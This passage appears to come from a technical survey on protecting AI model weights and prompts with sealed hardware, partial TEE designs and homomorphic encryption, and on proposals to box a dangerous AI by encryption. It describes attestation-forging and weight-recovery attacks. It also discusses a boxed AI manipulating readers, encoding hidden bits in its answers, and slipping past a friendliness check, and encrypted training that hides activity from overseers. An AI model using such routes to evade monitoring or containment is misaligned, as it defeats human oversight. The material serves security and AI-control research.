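6. The TEE decrypts the weights and the prompt and runs the model.
7. The TEE encrypts the answer for the user and sends it out.

Both owners must release a key before anyone can use the model on the data. The model owner has coarser control than in the cryptographic version, where withholding a partial decryption blocks a single answer. A TEE that already has the model key can keep producing answers until someone shuts it down. To approve each request, the owner would have to build a permission check into the software inside the TEE. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* mentions one possible check, which would run the model only after approval by a safety classifier.

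The protection depends not on a hard mathematical problem but on the chip maker, which vouches for the key that signs the attestation. Anyone who obtains such a key can sign a false statement about which software is running, and the key server cannot detect the forgery.

The software inside the TEE must also be trustworthy, because it handles everything in plaintext. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a small program that contains no secrets, so that the model owner, the data owner and the hosting company can all read its source code. If one of them compiles it, the others can check that the result matches the source by compiling it themselves and comparing the files, provided that compilation gives exactly the same output every time.

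A thief may find it easier to attack the key server than the chip. If the owner keeps the key with the cloud company that hosts the model, someone who takes over the owner's administrator account can change the release rule and decrypt the weights. The owner can avoid this by running the key server on their own machine, but then has to build and defend it. The owner can also create the key inside the TEE and never let it out. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a report by the research organisation RAND calls for this when a model is so dangerous that states might try to steal it.

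### What the protection costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on the same machine with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on slowed well-configured inference on B200 GPUs by about 1 to 3% and training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13%. Inference with standard software slowed by 30 to 40%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a small slowdown.

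The GPU calculates as fast as before. The extra time goes into encrypting its communication with the processor and with other GPUs. Each instruction that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a test program that imitates a language model generating text, with about 181 instructions per step, this made a large difference:

| How the processor sends the instructions | Without protection | With protection |
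|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs per step | 6,358 µs per step |
| Recorded in advance and sent together | 2,500 µs per step | 2,589 µs per step |

Independent measurements on the older H100 are less favourable. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), from Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, reports tests of models with 7 and 30 billion weights. The first token took 22 and 28% longer to arrive, and throughput fell by 15.0 and 17.5% relative to normal speed. The paper gives the throughput gaps as 17.7 and 21.1% because it divides by the slower speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) reports a loss of only 4 to 8% on the same type of GPU, shrinking as batches and inputs grew, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the H200.

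Homomorphic encryption made Llama 3 8B between 2,000 and 12,000 times slower in *Cerium*'s tests. The products use sealed hardware because its performance loss is far smaller, even at 40%.

### Products that protect weights and products that protect prompts

NVIDIA sells its confidential GPUs for cases where a model owner and a data owner distrust each other. In its reference design, the model owner delivers encrypted weights to the customer's own data centre. The customer controls the inputs and where the outputs go, and the model owner sees neither. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists two companies that protect weights this way: the AI company SpaceXAI, on Dell equipment, and Deepgram, for its speech models. Google offers Gemini for customers' own data centres, and The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* describes the protection as covering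 both the prompts and the model.

The customer also faces a risk in this arrangement, because the model owner supplies the software that reads the prompts. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists malicious software from the model owner among the dangers that the hardware does not stop. The customer therefore has to control the network connections as well, so that the software cannot send the prompts out.

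Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, aims instead to protect users' data. None of its five core requirements concerns hiding the model's weights. The first, according to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, is that the servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterwards. Apple publishes the server software, and its devices send data only to servers that attest to running a published version, according to Apple's announcement as quoted by 9to5Mac. Outsiders can therefore inspect how the servers handle personal data.

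The service originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's own data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that it would also run on Google's cloud, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple did not want to depend on confidential computing alone, so it keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. For components that could leak user data, attestation must also rely on at least two independent manufacturers.

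The AI developer Cohere likewise built its Model Vault Encrypted service to protect customers' text. Cohere's *Security Model* sets the goal that nobody, including Cohere, can read prompts or responses during inference.

Anthropic has described plans to protect both prompts and weights. Its design puts a small trusted program between the encrypted weights and the AI chips, and keeps most of the server software outside the trusted part. The chips will run only programs that several engineers have reviewed. In 2025, Anthropic called this early research and said it would rely on its computing providers for physical security, because not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing. It also suggested limiting how much data can leave a server that holds readable weights. Because weights are much larger than answers, such a limit could let answers through while slowing the theft of weights,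 even if an attacker got inside the server. At one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to leave.

### Attacks on the chips

Researchers have broken TEEs many times. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (Drean, Jepsen and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 43 attacks and notes that new ones appear every year. Most are side-channel attacks, in which software on the same machine infers secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing or use of shared memory caches. Some attacks have obtained the keys that sign attestations. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from a TEE by observing patterns in encrypted memory.

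In 2025, researchers published several physical attacks, including Battering RAM and WireTap, which worked on servers with older memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail, published a few weeks later, worked on DDR5, the type in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for watching a server's memory traffic at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts.

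Chuang and colleagues attacked processors whose memory encryption turns the same data into the same ciphertext each time, so someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values. They used this to recover attestation keys from Intel machines that still had Intel's highest trust rating. With those keys, they could sign false attestations for software running without any protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, which let them pass NVIDIA's check while running AI workloads without protection.

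A false attestation would be enough to steal a company's weights, though Chuang and colleagues did not do so. In step 4 of the procedure above, the key server would encrypt the model key under the thief's public key. The thief could then decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer, without attacking the machine that runs the model.

The chip makers do not plan to fix this. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position, and told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors. NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels.

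This exclusion matters much more in a customer's building than in a large cloud company's data centre. A cloud company has guards, and its staff would risk a valuable business by tampering with servers. In NVIDIA's design for customers' own data centres, the customer has the machine and is also the party the model owner wants to keep out. An honest customer bound by a contract will probably leave the machine alone, but the hardware protects the model much less well against one willing to spend $1,000 and take the legal risk.

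Some operators of TEE services have begun to check where a machine is, or to accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. Apple's hardware ledger could serve a similar purpose. These checks make a stolen attestation key less useful, but users must again trust whoever runs the building.

### Thefts that nobody reports

The product documents and attack papers above contain no confirmed case of a commercial model's weights being stolen from a confidential GPU. This is weak evidence of safety, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may not notice. Suppose that 100 companies ran models this way and none reported a theft. If every theft became public, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such deployments had lost their weights. If only one theft in twenty became public, that limit would rise to about 59%.

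Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend recording every use of the model key and keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. Both measures help against a thief who requests the key at an unusual time. But a request with a false attestation could look normal in the log, and someone who reads the weights from memory makes no request. A thief who then uses the model privately would also escape the fingerprint checks that can expose a stolen model offered as a public service.

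Deployed products provide good evidence about speed, reliability and what customers will pay for. Their evidence about security is better when outsiders are free to attack them. Apple says it will give researchers access to working servers through its bounty programme, which pays for reported flaws. A long period of serious but unsuccessful attacks would be stronger evidence of security than the same period without reports of theft.

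### Models on phones and laptops

Someone who wants to copy a model on their own phone can unpack the app, scan the phone's memory or, with more effort, watch the traffic between its chips. In 2021, Sun and others described the protection of models in mobile apps as "insufficient" in the title of a large study, which *Amulet* (2025) cites.

Samsung lets app developers encrypt their models, and its *Encrypt and execute model* claims that a developer can publish the encrypted file without exposing the model. The phone checks which app is making the request, and a program in the phone's sealed area derives the decryption key. A system service outside that program then decrypts the model and passes it to the phone's processors.

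Samsung's claim covers only attempts by other companies' apps to read the weights. Someone who had taken over the operating system could probably read them after the system service decrypts them. Samsung also warns that parts of a model can remain in GPU memory for some time after the app has finished, and that an approved app can still query the model to copy it, which no sealed hardware prevents.

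Keeping the whole model inside the sealed area would be safer but is difficult on a phone. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) proposes a design for TrustZone, the TEE in Arm processors, and describes a conflict between speed and memory. Keeping the weights in protected memory leaves less room for other apps, but if the phone removes them after each use, it has to load and decrypt gigabytes before it can answer again. Sealed areas on most devices also have no GPU. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) measured a 112-fold slowdown for inference entirely inside a TEE.

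### Keeping only part of the model sealed

Many designs therefore split the work. The device's ordinary GPU does the multiplications by the weights, which take most of the time, and the TEE does the rest. Because the user can read everything on the GPU, the TEE first disguises the weights, for example by shuffling them, and then corrects the results the GPU returns. LoRO, which works this way, takes only 1.49 times as long as unprotected inference.

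The correction has to be much quicker than the multiplication, or there is little reason not to do the whole computation in the TEE. This limits designers to simple disguises, such as shuffling a layer's weight vectors or multiplying each by a secret number. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) exploits the same weakness as in shuffled locks, because the disguised vectors still point in nearly the same directions as those of the public model that the owner fine-tuned.

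Wang and colleagues tested five published disguises on small language and image models. The copies they made from the disguised models did 1.67 times as well as copies trained only on the models' answers. Without a disguise, the figure was 1.70, so the five disguises gave almost no protection. The researchers then proposed another, ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret vector, the mask, to each weight vector.

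*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* broke ArrowCloak a year later by exploiting the shared mask. In this simplified example, the mask is (0, 0, 1):

| | Public model | Private model | Disguised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vector | (1.1, 1.9, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | 2·(1, 2, 1) + 9·(0, 0, 1) = (2, 4, 11) |
| Second vector | (2.9, −1.1, 6) | (3, −1, 6) | (3, −1, 6) − 6·(0, 0, 1) = (3, −1, 0) |

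The disguised vector (2, 4, 11) is closer in direction to the second public vector than to the first, so matching by direction gives the wrong answer. But the mask changes only the third number, so an attacker can ignore that number and match (2, 4) to (1.1, 1.9) and (3, −1) to (2.9, −1.1). In the real scheme, the mask can point in any direction, but it leaves a pattern common to all the vectors, which an attacker can find with standard linear algebra.

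The attack matched at least 99.92% of the vectors correctly in six tests, and the rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals for 94.39 to 99.54% of inputs. Using many masks at once weakens the attack. With 512 masks on BERT-Base, agreement fell to 48.05% on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. But correcting for 512 masks in one of the model's 768-by-768 layers takes about 786,000 multiplications per token inside the TEE, while the layer itself takes about 590,000, so the split would save no computation there.

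ArrowCloak's designers had also argued that breaking it was as hard as learning with errors, the lattice problem behind homomorphic encryption. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* points out that rewriting ArrowCloak as a lattice problem shows at most that someone who could solve lattice problems could break ArrowCloak. A security proof would have to show the reverse, that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve the lattice problem.

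A model trained from scratch would be harder to recover, and the tests used models much smaller than current ones. Still, *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the earlier schemes as either slow or insecure, and proposes another. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports weaknesses in related designs that hide values with noise prepared in advance. LoRO also disguises the weights by adding a small number of shared patterns, so an attack like the one on ArrowCloak may work on it too.

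### Sealed hardware combined with homomorphic encryption

A TEE can also hold only the decryption key, while an ordinary server computes on the ciphertexts. In *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving Solution for Outsourced Neural Network Inference* (Liu and Zhang, 2022), the model owner and the data owner both encrypt under a homomorphic public key that the TEE generates. The TEE decrypts only the result and re-encrypts it for the data owner. It takes the model owner's place in joint decryption, so the model owner can stay offline. But the listed steps include no check that the ciphertext sent to the TEE is a result of inference. A server working with the data owner could therefore submit the encrypted weights instead, as in the Silver Platter attack.

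Argos, a system by Drean and colleagues, could supply that check. It uses trusted hardware only to certify that the server ran the agreed program on the agreed ciphertexts. Since the data and weights stay encrypted throughout, a side-channel attack on the processor would not reveal them, and the key that signs the certificate is on a separate chip. Argos added an average of 3% to the time for homomorphic computation, whereas a cryptographic proof would multiply it by 10,000 to a million.

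A model owner could demand such a certificate before each partial decryption. Someone who forged it could still carry out a Silver Platter attack, but would also need a key holder to decrypt the stolen weights. With an ordinary TEE, a forged attestation is enough to obtain the model key. This approach requires the server to run the whole model homomorphically. Another limitation is that the Argos prototype runs on ordinary processors, while the fastest encrypted language models need GPUs.

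## Proposals to contain an AI system by encryption

Homomorphic encryption keeps a server from reading the model it runs. A few writers on AI safety have proposed using it instead to protect the world from the model. If a dangerous AI system runs only in encrypted form, nobody can read its output without the key, so the output cannot persuade or instruct anyone until it is decrypted.

These proposals are thought experiments and small demonstrations. They can show that an AI system would be contained if the encryption held, and that the arithmetic works on a tiny program. Nobody has tried this with a system capable of looking for flaws in the containment, so the proposals cannot show that the containment would work in that case.

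### Christiano's box

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, which Paul Christiano posted on the forum LessWrong in 2010, imagines a self-improving AI called Hal. Hal may be dangerous but is clever enough to design a safe successor. Christiano assumes that researchers already have a program that can check whether an AI is safe, or "certifiably friendly". The scheme then works as follows:

1. The operators encrypt Hal's code and the data it needs under a homomorphic public key, and keep the secret key well away from the computer.
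2. The computer runs Hal homomorphically for a limited time. Hal's proposed successor comes out encrypted.
3. The operators destroy Hal and run the checking program on the encrypted successor. They decrypt only the verdict, a single bit.
4. If the verdict is no, they decrypt nothing else. If it is yes, they run the successor homomorphically and decrypt only its output.

Christiano argues that disconnecting an ordinary computer from the network would not be enough to contain a superintelligence, because computing also produces heat and radio waves, and it is hard to know what a superintelligence could do with them. With encryption, the computer handles only ciphertexts. If the encrypted AI could affect its surroundings in a detectable way, an observer could use that effect to distinguish it from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. As long as the encryption holds,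 the operators learn only the length of the program.

The argument does not cover the machine that uses the secret key, since radiation from that machine might reveal the key. Christiano suggests using a quantum computer for the steps that use the key, or destroying the key, though revealing the final message would then require another cryptographic tool.

The box could also be useful without a test for friendliness. Suppose the operators ask for the two prime factors of 8,051, smaller one first, and the checking program releases an answer only if it is correct. Hal can then influence the reader only by giving the answer, 83 and 97, or failing to give it.

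### Trask's encrypted training

Trask, who writes as iamtrask, published a tutorial with working code in March 2017. He encrypted a network's weights and trained it on unencrypted data, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The predictions and the error used to correct the weights were also encrypted.

His encryption scheme handled only whole numbers, so he multiplied every value by 1,000. The product 0.2 × 0.5 becomes 200 × 500 = 100,000, and dividing by 1,000 twice gives 0.1. He also had to replace the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, with the first terms of a series:

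1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480.

At x = 1 the approximation gives 0.7313, and the true value is 0.7311. At x = 4 it gives 2.3 instead of 0.98, so the method works only if the values inside the network stay small.

Trask trained one network to compute XOR and another to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Whoever holds the key can decrypt either the whole network or single predictions, and he considers the second option safer. He also says that the outside world would look encrypted to the AI. His demonstration does not support this, because it encrypts the network but not the reviews that the network processes.

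The tutorial shows that a model can be trained under encryption on a very small scale. Trask chose the encryption scheme for its simplicity and says it may be less secure than others. The tutorial could not test containment, because its film review classifier is harmless even without encryption. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) nevertheless lists the method as one way to contain an AGI, an AI with general abilities, because a human operator decides when to decrypt its predictions and actions.

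### A box without hardness assumptions

Christiano's guarantee holds only if the underlying lattice problem is hard even for a superintelligence. AI systems have started to find weaknesses in cryptography. In July 2026, Willison described how Anthropic researchers had used Claude Mythos to find flaws in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and in a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither result had a practical impact, but the lattice algorithm that Anthropic published in November is more relevant to homomorphic encryption. Breaking the encryption would remove the proof that nothing leaks, and anyone with a copy of the ciphertexts could decrypt the AI. It would not automatically release the AI, because the AI's outputs would still be ciphertexts.

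Terrisse tried to avoid the problem by using perfect secrecy, which holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. In December 2023, *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* proposed using Min Liang's homomorphic encryption scheme, which runs only on quantum computers and would make programs at most three times slower.

About four months later, Terrisse reported in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* that the scheme leaks information. If a program returns to its starting state after two steps for one input and after three for another, the ciphertext repeats after the same number of steps, so an observer can tell the inputs apart. Terrisse repaired the scheme for some quantum operations, but not enough to run every program.

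Earlier theorems had already shown that success was unlikely. *Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* (2014) proves that a deterministic scheme needs exponential overhead if it can run every program and hides the plaintext perfectly. Newman (2018) extended these limits in *Further Limitations on Information-Theoretically Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* and concluded that efficient schemes are impossible under the strongest definitions of security.

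In July 2026, Terrisse gave up on homomorphic encryption. *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* instead divides the program among three computers, using secure multi-party computation, a technique from the 1980s. To share the number 3, the owner picks a random slope, say 2, and gives the computers the values of 3 + 2t at t = 1, 2 and 3. Another number, 4, gets the slope 5. With all arithmetic modulo 97:

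| | First computer | Second computer | Third computer | Value at t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Shares of 4 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 4 |
| Sum of the shares | 14 | 21 | 28 | 7 |
| Product of the shares | 45 | 1 | 74 | 12 |

The first computer's share, 5, reveals nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is exactly one slope that would produce that share. Each computer can add and multiply its own shares, and the results encode 3 + 4 and 3 × 4. But the products lie on a parabola, so the computers have to exchange messages to get back to a straight line before they can keep multiplying. Two computers would be too few, because with perfect secrecy they could compute XOR but not AND.

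This removes the hardness assumption but assumes instead that the computers are kept physically separate, because any two of them could find the secret by pooling their shares. For example, the shares 5 and 7 give the slope 2 and then the secret 3. Terrisse's basic version also assumes that all the computers follow the protocol. To prevent accidental leaks between them, Terrisse recommends putting them at least a kilometre apart, in shielded and guarded buildings connected only by a secure cable.

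In Terrisse's demonstration, a pattern in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation that can in principle compute anything, ran about three times slower than normal. The three "computers" were lists in a single program, so this figure excludes network delays. A signal takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, and each layer of multiplications has to wait for one exchange. A billion consecutive layers would add about an hour at that distance, or 16 months if the computers were on opposite sides of the Earth. Adding more computers reduces the number of exchanges.

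### Someone has to read the output

The encryption controls when people see an answer but not how the answer affects them. A decrypted text could manipulate its readers, and a decrypted program could contain a hidden flaw. Better cryptography would not prevent either harm, because both occur after decryption.

In reply, Christiano proposes releasing only answers that leave the AI little choice in what to say. When one commenter suggested asking the AI for a textbook on building a friendly AI, Christiano said he would be very afraid to give an AI such a powerful channel, even if several generations of researchers rewrote the book. An AI that could manipulate readers through the textbook could also get them to write a similar one for the next generation.

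Narrow questions reduce the risk, but they also reduce what people can learn from the AI. If a problem has 1,024 acceptable solutions, the AI can encode a 10-bit message in its choice of solution. With a thousand such problems, it could send 10,000 bits, enough for a page of text. The operators can limit this by asking for one particular solution, such as the smallest, if the checking program can confirm that it is the smallest.

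Christiano later doubted that such a restricted AI would matter much. In a comment on *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption*, which proposes rewarding progress on the encryption, he expected widely used AI systems to cause serious trouble well before a confined one could transform anything. He recalled that the 2010 idea had mostly amused him because it would use encryption to protect people from data, when people normally use it to protect the data.

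### The checking program has to exist

Checking factors is easy, but nobody has a program that can certify an AI as friendly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected under Christiano's post that the scheme requires an unlikely situation in which people can build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind it designed is friendly, but can't build a friendly AI themselves. The proofs he had in mind were meant to preserve the good intentions of trusted programmers as an AI modifies itself. Judging a finished AI from a hostile designer would require much stronger methods.

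Christiano thought people were very unlikely to build a friendly AI before a hostile one. He also argued that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof. Hal could supply the proof along with the successor, and other commenters noted that a computer can check a proof mechanically, which is usually much easier than finding one. People would still need a formal definition of friendliness, and Christiano conceded that writing one might be as hard as the original problem. If the definition had a gap, Hal could supply a dangerous successor with a valid proof that it met the definition.

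The check runs on ciphertexts, but the hard part is deciding what to check, which is a question about AI, not cryptography. A mistake in that decision causes harm after decryption. Christiano agreed that "the weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine."

### Cost

The cost objection is mostly about cryptography. *FHE can't save us*, first posted in August 2024 and since revised, argues that homomorphic encryption makes computation 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower, which is too slow for training a leading model. The measured slowdowns for running Llama 3 8B, 2,000 to 12,000 times, fall within that range. At 2,000 times the normal cost, a $100 million training run would cost $200 billion.

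The post also gives a formula in which computing time doubles with every additional sequential operation. This cannot be right for schemes with bootstrapping, where computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations. Under the formula, a hundred sequential operations would multiply computing time by about 10³⁰, yet language models that need far more than a hundred already run under encryption. The case against encrypted training therefore depends on the measured slowdown, which could shrink. According to the post, special hardware might reduce it to between 10 and 100 times under very optimistic assumptions.

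Christiano wrote in his later comment that even a factor of 10 "seems like pushing it a whole lot", and he expected lower-overhead protection against side channels to be more useful. Another commenter suggested putting test computers in shielded rooms, with cables that carry data in only one direction, and fully resetting the computers after every test. These measures give no mathematical guarantee, but they let the AI run at full speed.

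*FHE can't save us* adds that companies develop AI to deploy it, so they have little reason to pay for a box that restricts deployment. This part of the objection concerns what happens after decryption and would apply even if the encryption cost nothing.

### The power of the key holder

Whoever holds the key to a contained superintelligence decides who benefits from it, and could release it. *FHE can't save us* warns that this concentration of power might be as dangerous as a misaligned AI. It suggests splitting the key among representatives of different nations or institutions, so that decryption requires at least m of the n holders.

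A higher threshold m makes misuse harder, but it also lets a smaller group of key holders block a useful answer. With nine holders and a threshold of five, any five can open the box, and it takes five to block a decryption. Raising the threshold to seven means that any three can block one. The key holders also need proof that they are decrypting the verdict and not a message from the AI, because a dishonest server could swap the ciphertexts, as in the Silver Platter attack.

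Splitting the decryption key among several holders stops any one of them from acting alone. People must still decide who the holders should be and what they should approve, and the split key offers no protection once the holders decrypt the whole model.

In a passage they drafted for their MachinaIO proposal but left out of the visible text, Sora and Enrico sketched a way to do without human key holders. Anyone could run an encrypted AGI, but the decryption key would be inside an obfuscated program that releases a result only with proof that the use complies with a published policy. For example, people could allow the AGI to use their medical records to design cancer drugs but not deadly viruses. Obfuscation is nowhere near able to handle such a program. Even if it were, whoever writes the policy would hold the power, and the checking problem would remain because the program would need a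 reliable way to tell a cure from a weapon.

### Encrypted activity is hard to inspect

The last objection is that encryption that hides an AI's thoughts and plans from the server also hides them from regulators, and from safety researchers who lack the key. A developer could train a dangerous system on ordinary rented cloud computers without the cloud company knowing what it was running.

Terrisse raised the concern that the quantum scheme could help bad actors hide a training run from the authorities, and considered stopping the work. The second post concludes that the danger would come from the scheme's speed, since slower homomorphic encryption is already secure enough to keep the authorities out. Terrisse expected most bad actors to be caught before the training run, because writing the software probably takes more people and time than the run does, but still considered helping them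 hide the run a significant harm.

An overseer could still inspect an encrypted AI by running a monitoring program on it under encryption and having the key holder decrypt only the verdict, as in Christiano's third step. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) proposes privacy-preserving safety audits for AI agents based on language models. But investigators trying to find out why a system failed would learn much less from a verdict than from the full record. The overseer also needs proof that the monitor examined the program that is actually running, and a key holder with something to hide could refuse to decrypt the result.
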